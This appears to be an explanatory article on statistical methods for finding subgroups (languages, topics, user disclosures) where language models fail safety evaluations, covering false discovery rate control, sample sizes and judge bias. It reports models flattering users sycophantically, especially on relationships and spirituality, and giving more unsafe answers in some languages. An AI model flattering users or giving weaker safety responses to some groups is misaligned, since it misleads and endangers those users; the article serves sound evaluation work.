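# Finding subgroups where AI models fail safety evaluations while controlling false alarms

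## How averages hide local failures and searches raise false alarms

A safety evaluation of a language model (an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt) measures how often the model responds in ways its evaluators consider unsafe. The evaluators collect the model's responses to a set of prompts, and a judge, either a person or a second model, labels each response by written rules. A *failure* is a response that those rules classify as unsafe or misaligned, such as a recipe for a weapon or flattery when the user needed frank advice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its Mythos 5.1 model on harmful requests, malicious uses of coding agents, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Evaluators usually report the results as a failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of responses.

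That rate is an average, and its value depends on the mix of prompts. A *subgroup* is a set of prompts or users that a stated rule picks out, such as all prompts in one language. If the prompts divide into subgroups with shares w₁, w₂, … and failure rates r₁, r₂, …, the overall rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

A subgroup with a small share can therefore have a very high rate and barely move R.

In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 prompts, a model fails on 200, or 2%. The audit includes 250 prompts about medication doses, and the model fails on 50 of them, or 20%. It fails on 150 of the other 9,750, or about 1.5%. If the model had done no worse on the medication prompts than on the rest, the overall rate would have been about 1.5%, so a thirteenfold difference in risk raises the overall rate by only about half a percentage point. An overall rate of 2% could even hide a subgroup of 200 prompts on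 which the model fails every time.

### Documented cases

Real evaluations have produced results much like the invented one. *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to Anthropic's system card (its safety documentation) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that break the usage rules, a failure rate of about 2.2%. On one topic, illegal and controlled substances, the model failed more than 25% of the time, against less than 5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had just added that topic to the test. On a second, harder set of prompts that did not include it, the model scored 99.14%, about the same as its predecessors. These figures are second-hand, but they illustrate how much an average can depend on whether the test includes the weak topic.

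Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users more than their case deserves, also varies by topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers 37,657 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of all the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. With some 4,500 relationship conversations, chance can't explain the higher rate. Part of the gap could arise because the classifier misclassified warmth as flattery, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand.

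Languages are probably the best-known subgroups. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 23 languages. They ranked the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Averaged over the models, the refusal rate was 87.9% in ten high-resource languages such as English and Chinese, 78.9% in seven mid-resource languages, and 43.9% in six low-resource languages such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. A plain average over all 23 languages is about 74%, roughly 14 percentage points below the rate for high-resource languages and 30 points above the rate for low-resource ones.

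An evaluator who checks only low-resource languages can miss models that fail most often in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations (a model together with its sampling settings) from five commercial families in ten languages, collecting 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two configurations failed most often in English. The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and correcting for replies in which the model had misunderstood the prompt changed these rates by less than a percentage point. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but eight GPT configurations had joined the list and eight Grok configurations had left it.

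A model's safety responses can also depend on what users disclose about themselves. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient vignettes and ran each in 16 variants, for 960 responses. In one vignette, a 27-year-old reports having thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, although the patient was in the same danger.

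The same study's headline figure is less reliable. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 responses. Those responses came from only four vignettes about two conditions, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of the same four vignettes to six other models. The error rate was 17% when the models had to choose a lettered option and 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. Part of a subgroup's measured failure rate can therefore come from how the evaluator asks and scores, though this doesn't clear ChatGPT Health, which the paper did not test. According to Medical Brief, an OpenAI spokesperson said the ChatGPT Health study did not reflect how people typically use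 the service.

*Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) varied the disclosure more systematically. It tested three open-weight models on 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum, presenting each question alone and with each of 16 short user biographies, for 1,649 conditions per model. Answers to users who stated a high body mass index scored about 15 points lower for safety, out of 100, than answers to matched users who stated a low one. In one model the gap was 25 points. Differences by gender and race were generally under five points. These are average scores, so they don't convert directly into failure rates. The judge, another language model, rated risk lower than a clinician did in 18% of the labels compared, and higher in 7%. A separate paper, *Safe for Whom?* (2025), reports a related gap on a seven-point scale. Health advice scored about 5 for users with low vulnerability.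 For highly vulnerable users it scored 3, rising to almost 4 when the prompt disclosed more about their circumstances.

### Failing examples and failure modes

Since the weak subgroup differs between models, an evaluator must search for it. The evaluator will first find individual bad responses. One transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent proves that it can, and a developer may need no further evidence before acting on an outcome that serious.

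*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failure modes, which are patterns that link a kind of input to a kind of output, from failure cases, which are single noteworthy instances. For safety evaluations, the relevant pattern is a raised failure rate. "This model fails more often in Swahili" is a claim about a rate, and it covers Swahili prompts that nobody has sent yet. A transcript of one Swahili failure can't establish it, because a model that fails 2% of the time in every language will also produce Swahili failures. One response doesn't even reliably show how the model usually responds to that prompt, because the wording of its responses is partly random. This is why Zhang and colleagues collected ten responses to each prompt at each setting.

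The crisis banner appeared 16 out of 16 times without laboratory results and 0 out of 16 times with them. This leaves no serious doubt about the effect on that one patient's messages, but it doesn't show whether laboratory results suppress the banner for other patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues then examined 14 vignettes of suicidal thoughts, half of them without laboratory results. The banner appeared for only four and never appeared in any variant of the other ten. Laboratory results therefore could not have been the whole explanation, and an evaluator who had reported the first contrast as the failure mode would have described the problem too narrowly.

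### What chance produces in a search

A claim about a rate needs a statistical test, which starts from a *null hypothesis*: the statement that the subgroup's failure rate is no higher than a set reference level. In the invented audit the obvious reference level is the overall rate of 2%. Suppose that 50 of the prompts are in Swahili and that four of them fail, an observed rate of 8%. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of data at least as extreme as those observed. If each prompt fails independently with probability 2%, the probability of exactly k failures among 50 is

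P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(50, k) counts the ways to choose k prompts out of 50. Four or more failures then have probability 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) − P(3), or about 0.018. By a common convention the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most 0.05. The rejection is a *flag*, a claim that the subgroup's failure rate exceeds the reference level.

The 0.018 is calculated on the assumption that Swahili is fine and measures how surprising the data would then be, so it should not be read as the probability that Swahili is fine.

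The opposite error is to miss a subgroup whose failure rate really is raised. *Power* is the probability of flagging such a subgroup, and it grows with the number of prompts and the size of the increase. If the true Swahili rate were 8%, a sample of 50 prompts would produce the four failures needed for a flag only 57% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues' comparison of patients by race had low power. ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice to 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points in favor of Black patients to 14 points against them, so the result doesn't rule out a disparity.

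So far there has been only one subgroup. Now divide the audit's 10,000 prompts into 200 subgroups of 50, and suppose that none of them has a real problem. Each still has a 1.8% chance of showing four or more failures. On average, then, between three and four of the 200 will have an observed failure rate of at least 8%, four times the overall rate, through luck alone. Small whole-number counts make the test stricter here than its nominal 5%, since three failures are too few for a flag and four are more than enough. With larger subgroups the chance of a false flag comes close to the full 5%, and the expected number is

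200 × 0.05 = 10 false flags.

Each of the ten would come with a statistically significant p-value and a few real, alarming transcripts. Cherian and Candès (2023) remark in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that finding some disparity is "hardly surprising" when an auditor compares many subgroups on several measures. Overlap between subgroups does not change the expected number of false flags, but it makes them cluster. For example, if a sample happens to contain unusually many failures on Swahili medical prompts, it can trigger flags for Swahili, for medicine and for the combination.

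Two standard measures describe this risk over a whole search. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of raising at least one false flag. For m independent tests at the 5% level, with no real problems anywhere, it is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which exceeds 50% at 14 tests and 99.99% at 200. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when there are no flags. An evaluator who uses the false discovery rate accepts a few false flags as long as most flags are real.

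To illustrate the false discovery rate, suppose that 10 of the 200 subgroups truly have raised failure rates and that the test has 80% power. The expected counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate really raised | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Failure rate not raised | 9.5 | 180.5 | 190 |
| Total | 17.5 | 182.5 | 200 |

The evaluator can expect 8 true flags and 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false ones. About 54% of the flags are false, even though every one of them passed a test at the 5% level. More generally, with m₀ sound subgroups, m₁ bad ones and a test level of α, the false discovery rate is roughly

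m₀α / (m₀α + m₁ × power).

The share of flags that are false depends heavily on the number of bad subgroups and the test's power, and the evaluator usually knows neither. If 50 of the 200 subgroups were bad, the same test would produce an average of 40 true flags and 7.5 false ones, so about 16% of the flags would be false. If only 10 were bad and the power were 30%, it would average 3 true flags and 9.5 false ones, or 76% false. With 10 bad subgroups, testing at 1% instead of 5% cuts the average number of false flags to 1.9, but it also lowers the power unless the evaluator collects more prompts.

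An evaluator can instead decide in advance what false discovery rate to tolerate, meaning the expected share of flags that are false. Cherian and Candès did this in an audit of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using records on 6,781 people, they examined 58 subgroups by race, gender and age, and flagged those whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, while holding the false discovery rate at about 10%. For a fixed list of subgroups, the usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which uses each subgroup's p-value to decide which ones to flag. Searches in which a language model proposes the subgroups need such control too, since Madras and colleagues measured high false discovery rates without it.

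## Deciding what to measure and how much data to collect

Before evaluators can control any of these error rates, they have to decide what counts as a failure, how to divide the prompts into subgroups, what rate to compare each subgroup's failure rate with, and how many prompts and responses to collect. Ideally, they make these decisions before seeing any results. An evaluator who tries three definitions of failure and keeps the one that makes the results for Swahili look worst has run three tests, even if they report only one.

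### The failure label

Most responses are easy to label, so the exact definition of a failure matters mainly for borderline ones, which can be more common in some subgroups than in others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Off-topic and meaningless responses were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. A garbled reply to a question about money laundering doesn't help a criminal, but it isn't a refusal either. Counting such replies as failures makes the models look less safe in these three languages, while counting them as passes can make a model look safe merely because it writes the language poorly. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for edge cases. An evaluator who does the same should report how often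 it occurs in each subgroup.

A rule can also apply in one country but not in another. One copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotators worked from Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so copying the poem would not infringe it.

If the rules don't clearly define what counts as unsafe, each judge has to decide for itself. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge the same answers to questions about finance and other regulated fields. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges were more lenient. Either position is defensible, but the evaluator should choose one and write it down.

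A text may have no single right label for offensiveness, because groups differ in what they find offensive. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, define the target as the share of a stated group who would object to a text. They found that one model's estimate of that share was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five group members. They still recommend human raters for rare groups and for combinations of identities, which are often the subgroups of most interest.

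### The reference rate and the smallest excess worth flagging

In the invented audit, the reference level was the overall failure rate of 2%. This works for small subgroups, but a large one pulls the overall rate toward its own. Suppose half the prompts are in English, and the model fails on 3% of those and 1% of the rest. The English failure rate is then 1.5 times the overall rate, but three times the rate for the other prompts. Comparing each subgroup with the prompts outside it solves this problem, but gives every subgroup a slightly different reference level.

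Both references are relative, so a model that failed on 30% of prompts of every kind would have no subgroup above either. An evaluator with an absolute standard, such as a 1% limit in a release policy, can test each subgroup against that limit instead. The previous model's rate is a good reference for checking whether an update increased failures. The failure rate in English is a risky reference for other languages, since Zhang and colleagues found that many configurations failed most often in English.

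A subgroup can also exceed the reference only because its prompts are harder. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) dealt with this by having native speakers translate the same 500 prompts into each of 12 South Asian languages. An evaluator working with ordinary user traffic can't do this, but should at least compare prompts on the same topic.

How large an excess is worth flagging depends on the harm. With 5,000 prompts in a subgroup, a test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5%, and few developers would act on a rise that small. Cherian and Candès avoided such flags by building a margin of five percentage points into their null hypothesis. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, measures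 how often users see content that breaks the rules. The system alerts staff only when a weekly change exceeds a minimum set for each policy. Suppose the evaluator in the invented audit wants to catch subgroups that fail at least 6% of the time, three times the reference rate.

### Four ways to define subgroups

The easiest attributes to collect are metadata, which a system records alongside each prompt, such as the user's country or the product they were using. They require no interpretation, and anyone can apply them to new data. Dobi and colleagues store metadata with a single daily sample, so they can calculate a rate for each country or part of the site without drawing another sample. But metadata cover only what someone thought to record, and few systems record whether a user is in distress.

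A risk taxonomy sorts prompts by the kind of harm they could lead to. Vij and colleagues used five categories, and *IndicSafe* has nine. AIRBench, a safety benchmark with categories drawn from regulations and company policies, divides 5,694 prompts among 314 categories, or about 18 prompts each. A flag in one of these categories is easy to understand and to assign to the staff responsible for that policy. But taxonomies usually describe the request rather than the person making it, so the average for eating disorders would hide the gap that Wang and colleagues found between users with high and low body mass indexes.

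A language model can tag each prompt by answering a question about it, such as whether the user mentions a medical condition. The evaluator can ask about anything, but the tagger will make mistakes. If half the prompts with a tag don't belong there, a subgroup with a true failure rate of 10% will appear to have a rate of 6% when other prompts fail 2% of the time. The tagger should see only the prompt. Showing it the response as well can cause a more serious error, because a dangerous question is easier to recognize after reading a dangerous answer, so the tag would partly record the failure itself.

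Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. An evaluator can treat a cluster of neighboring prompts as a subgroup without first naming an attribute, which makes embeddings useful for finding subgroups automatically. However, a cluster has no description until someone reads its prompts, and the prompts in it can change when the evaluator changes the embedding model or the number of clusters. A claim about a cluster is therefore harder for someone else to check than a claim about prompts in Swahili.

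Combining attributes quickly reduces the number of examples in each subgroup, wherever the attributes come from. Suppose the hypothetical audit covers 12 languages, 20 topics and 5 types of user, all equally common.

| Division of the 10,000 prompts | Cells | Prompts per cell | Failures expected per cell at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 12 | 833 | 16.7 |
| Topic | 20 | 500 | 10 |
| Language and topic | 240 | 42 | 0.8 |
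| Language, topic and user type | 1,200 | 8 | 0.2 |

Most of the smallest cells will contain no failures, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to find methods that work for fewer than 100 items, and recommends the Wilson interval for a single failure rate. This interval contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed rate. For eight prompts and no failures, it runs from 0 to 32%. The popular bootstrap method, which repeatedly resamples the observed data, would give an interval from 0 to 0, because it can't draw a failure from a set that has none. In the simulations, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow at these sample sizes. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

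Real benchmarks have the same problem. *IndicSafe* has 6,000 prompts, but dividing them among 12 languages and nine categories leaves between 45 and 125 prompts for each combination of language and category. An evaluator with a limited budget does better testing single attributes and a few combinations chosen for a reason, such as medical questions in languages the model handles poorly.

### How many prompts a subgroup needs

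The required number depends on the reference rate p₀, the rate p₁ that the evaluator wants to detect, the level of the test and the power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, derives the usual formula from the normal approximation, which treats the observed failure rate as following a bell curve. If the true rate is p, the standard deviation of that curve is √(p(1 − p)/n). The evaluator flags the subgroup when the observed rate is at least z₁ standard deviations above p₀. For the desired power, this threshold must also lie z₂ standard deviations below p₁. The two conditions together give

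n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. With rates of 2% and 6%, the square roots are 0.140 and 0.237. The numerator is therefore 0.430. Dividing it by 0.04 and squaring the result gives about 116 prompts.

That is enough for one test. An evaluator with 200 subgroups can test each at a level of 0.025% (5% divided by 200), which keeps the probability of any false flag at or below 5%. z₁ then rises to 3.48, and the formula gives about 295 prompts per subgroup, only about two and a half times as many as for a single test. But if the subgroups don't overlap, the total is 59,000, and the audit has only 10,000 prompts, enough for about 40 subgroups of 250.

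The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the size of the excess. Detecting a failure rate of 4% instead of 6% in a single test would take about 390 prompts instead of 116. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies a two-sided version of the formula to how often judges reverse their verdicts. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 185 items, and a rise from 5% to 8% takes 477. Rarer failures also require more data. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of labeled responses needed for a given relative precision grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. Detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.6% would take about 1,200 prompts.

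When failures are rare, the normal approximation gives only a first estimate. The number of failures in a random sample follows the binomial distribution, and NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* bases its tests on that distribution. With 116 prompts, the normal approximation leads to a flag at five failures. If the true failure rate is 2%, five or more failures occur by chance 8.4% of the time, well above the test's stated false alarm rate of 5%. An exact binomial test requires at least six failures, which occur by chance 3.0% of the time. However, its power is about 70% instead of the planned 80%, and it first reaches 80% at 131 prompts.

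The discrepancy grows at stricter significance levels. With 295 prompts, an evaluator using the normal approximation would flag a subgroup at 15 or more failures, which chance produces about 0.1% of the time, four times the intended 0.025%. The exact test requires 17 failures, and its power is only about 60%. An evaluator can use the formula to estimate the sample size, then calculate the exact error rate and power for a few sizes near it.

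### How many responses to collect for each prompt

It is often easier to collect more responses to the same prompts than to write new prompts. But a model that fails once on a prompt is more likely to fail on it again, so the extra responses partly repeat what the evaluator already knows. If ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, then m responses to each of k prompts carry as much information about the average failure rate as

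km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent responses. The correlation is 0 if all prompts have the same failure probability, and 1 if the model always fails on some prompts and never on the others. Amin and colleagues use the same algebra for the average of several raters whose errors are correlated.

Suppose the evaluator collects five responses to each of 300 Swahili prompts and ρ is 0.5. The denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 1,500 responses are equivalent to about 500 independent ones. Treating all 1,500 as independent would make a confidence interval too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Even an unlimited number of responses to these 300 prompts would be equivalent to no more than 600 independent ones. New prompts therefore help much more than repeated responses when estimating a subgroup's failure rate.

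Collecting more responses per prompt helps answer a different question, which is whether a prompt can make the model fail at all. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran the 5,694 AIRBench prompts through two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, collecting five responses to each prompt and then, in a separate run, 150.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
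|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate with 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, prompts with a failure in 150 responses | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The average rates barely changed, so five responses per prompt were enough to estimate them, but far too few to rule out failures on individual prompts. A prompt with a 2% chance of failure per response has a 90% chance of producing no failures in five responses. The Qwen results also suggest that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated. If every response had an independent 7.5% chance of failure, about 32% of prompts would have failed at least once in five tries, but only 13.5% did.

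The share of prompts that fail at least once rises with the number of responses per prompt, so comparing subgroups on this measure is misleading when they have different numbers of responses. For Qwen, the share was 13.5% with five responses and 27.3% with 150.

Collecting 150 responses to every prompt is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether the first five could identify prompts worth sampling further. They trained a classifier on embeddings and simple text features, such as length and readability, and used it to rank the prompts with no failures so far by predicted risk. For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top tenth (40.8%) later failed, which was 2.54 times the rate among all the ranked prompts. For Gemma, the ratio was 1.87. Ranking prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed achieved much of this gain without a classifier,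 with ratios of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma. Such a ranking is useful for finding failures, but the failure rate among the selected prompts is inflated because they were chosen as likely to fail, so it can't serve as the rate for a subgroup.

Their judge was another language model, GPT-4o-mini. One of the two researchers labeled 200 responses without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 80.0%. Judge errors matter more with 150 responses per prompt than with five. If a judge wrongly fails one safe response in a thousand, and its errors are independent, about 14% of prompts that get only safe responses will still show at least one "failure" in 150 tries. Some of the 790 hidden failures could therefore be judge errors, although the low figure for Gemma suggests that random errors of this kind were less common than one in a thousand.

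Repeated responses also help an evaluator learn how a model usually responds to each prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts. With three responses, the figure was 95%.

### Judges that make more errors in some subgroups

Collecting more data does nothing to correct a biased judge. If the true failure rate is θ, and the judge catches a share r of the failures and wrongly fails a share f of the safe responses, Dobi and colleagues give the measured rate as

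rθ + f(1 − θ)

Because most responses are safe, even a small false positive rate f can account for a large share of the measured failures. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if the true failure rate and f are both 0.1%, about half of the measured failures are false.

Suppose that the model in the invented audit fails on 2% of prompts in both English and Swahili, and that the judge catches 90% of failures in both languages. The judge wrongly fails 0.5% of safe responses in English but 5% in Swahili, perhaps because it misreads idioms. The measured failure rates are then about 2.3% in English and 6.7% in Swahili. With 300 Swahili prompts, the evaluator would expect about 20 measured failures, more than enough to flag Swahili even at the significance level used for 200 tests, but about 15 of them would be safe responses. A judge that missed most Swahili failures would instead hide a real problem.

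Agreement between real judges and human annotators varies by language. Vij and colleagues had people label the responses in every language and found that these labels differed from the judge's on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, while four of the ten languages had rates of 5% or less. The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these responses and so missed failures. Some of the variation may come from the annotators, because most languages had only a few and each institute labeled its own languages.

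Translation alone can also change a verdict. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the same advice into five other languages, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched across languages only 80% of the time. Another judge, Command A, reached 98.7%, mainly because it gave almost everything the same label. Its agreement after correcting for chance was 0.09, where 1 is perfect. High agreement is easy to achieve when failures are rare. In the invented audit, a judge that passed every response would be right 98% of the time.

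Dialects raise the same problem. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity classifier scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as Standard American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score responses during a language model's training, were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences when the text was in African American Language. If a safety judge has a similar bias and the model responds in the user's dialect, speakers of that dialect will appear to receive more unsafe responses.

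Researchers can expose such errors by having people label a random sample of responses in each subgroup and comparing their labels with the judge's. Too few studies do this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual and low-resource settings and found that they tended to overtrust the judge and often relied on only one. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri did better by having bilingual annotators label 3,000 responses spread evenly over languages, categories and models. Agreement with the judge, corrected for chance, was 0.64, which is respectable but complicates their headline result that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages. If each label independently had an 84% chance of matching a prompt's usual label, only about 12% of prompts would have 12 matching labels.

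The human labels have to come from people who know the language or dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators over-label African American English as offensive, but did so less often when researchers told them a tweet's likely dialect.

With human labels for a subgroup, the evaluator can estimate r and f there and solve the equation above for the true rate:

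θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

For Swahili this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%, and the false difference disappears. If the evaluator used the English error rates for Swahili instead, the formula would give 6.9%, which is slightly worse than the uncorrected 6.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same problem with two models answering biology questions. The judges recognized correct answers much more reliably for one model than for the other, so applying one model's error rates to both could lead an evaluator to conclude confidently that the worse model was better.

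### Statistics with imperfect judges

An estimate of the judge's errors is uncertain, and the final p-value should reflect this. Arawjo's evalstats package uses *prediction-powered inference*, which combines many judge labels with a small random sample of human ones. The basic method takes the average of all the judge's scores and adds the average of the human score minus the judge score in the sample. The confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both averages. Evalstats uses a refined version that gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human scores poorly.

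Arawjo illustrates the need for this with 860 student essays on four topics. Six language models scored the essays, and their average score met a common standard for "substantial agreement" with human raters. A standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The topics are subgroups, and the false difference between them came entirely from the models, which scored one topic too high and another too low. After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the p-value was 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

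The value of the judge's labels depends on its squared correlation with the human labels, ρ² (here a correlation between raters, not between responses). With N judge labels and n human labels, the combination is worth roughly

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human labels. With 30 human labels, 300 judge labels and a ρ² of 0.4, that is about 47. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

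Correcting a judge's errors is much easier for essay scores than for rare failures. At a failure rate of 2%, a random sample of 30 responses has a 55% chance of containing no failures, so it provides very little information about how many the judge misses. An evaluator can instead label a larger share of the responses that the judge marked as failures, as long as each label is weighted by the inverse of the response's chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues use the same weighting to sample risky content more heavily without biasing their estimates.

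In the Swahili example, a Swahili speaker could read all 20 measured failures and a random 60 of the 280 passes. Each of the 60 would count for 280/60, or about 4.7 responses. If the reader confirms five of the failures and finds none among the 60 passes, the estimated failure rate is 5/300, or 1.7%, and the original reason for the flag no longer holds. But finding no failures in 60 passes is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5% among all 280, or up to 14 more failures, so showing that Swahili is safe would take many more labels than showing that the judge was wrong.

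## Testing a fixed list of subgroups

Once the labels are reliable, an evaluator who listed the subgroups before seeing any results can test them all in a few lines of code. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each subgroup, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and applies a rule for how many subgroups to flag, starting with the smallest p-value. The choice of rule matters, since four standard rules flag one, two, three and five subgroups given the same ten p-values.

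All four rules require valid p-values. A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it falls at or below any number c is at most c (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). The null hypothesis that a failure rate is no higher than 2% covers every rate from 0 to 2%, so the evaluator calculates the p-value at 2%, the rate in that range most likely to produce many failures by chance. No rule can correct a p-value that is invalid because the judge is biased or the evaluator treated repeated responses as independent.

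### The four rules

Let m be the number of subgroups tested, including any that the evaluator later decides not to report.

Bonferroni's rule flags every subgroup with a p-value of at most α/m. Each sound subgroup then has at most an α/m chance of a false flag, so the probability of any false flag, the family-wise error rate, is at most α.

Holm's rule compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and flags all the subgroups before it. The guarantee is the same as Bonferroni's. Suppose that m₀ of the subgroups are sound. When the rule reaches the first sound one, it has passed at most m − m₀ others, so the threshold is no higher than α/m₀. A false flag therefore requires at least one of the m₀ sound subgroups to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, which has probability at most α. Holm's rule flags everything that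 Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except simplicity.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) introduced the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), which controls the false discovery rate instead. The evaluator chooses a tolerable rate q, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k subgroups with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate is at most q × m₀/m.

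The Benjamini-Yekutieli rule is the same except that it replaces q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (2001) that this version keeps the false discovery rate at or below q no matter how the tests depend on each other. The divisor is 2.93 for ten subgroups and 5.88 for 200.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten subgroups and sets α and q to 0.10. The table gives the threshold for each p-value under each rule.

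| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.0111 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.0143 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.0200 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.07 | 0.0239 |
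| 8 | 0.38 | 0.010 | 0.0333 | 0.08 | 0.0273 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.09 | 0.0307 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.010 | 0.1000 | 0.10 | 0.0341 |
| Flags | | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

An uncorrected test at the 5% level would flag the same five subgroups as BH, but only because the BH threshold happens to be 0.05 when five of ten subgroups are flagged. On a list of 200 subgroups, five flags would require five p-values of 0.0025 or less. Every subgroup on the list makes the others harder to flag, so an evaluator should leave out those with too few prompts to produce a significant result. This is legitimate as long as the choice is based on the number of prompts and not on the number of failures.

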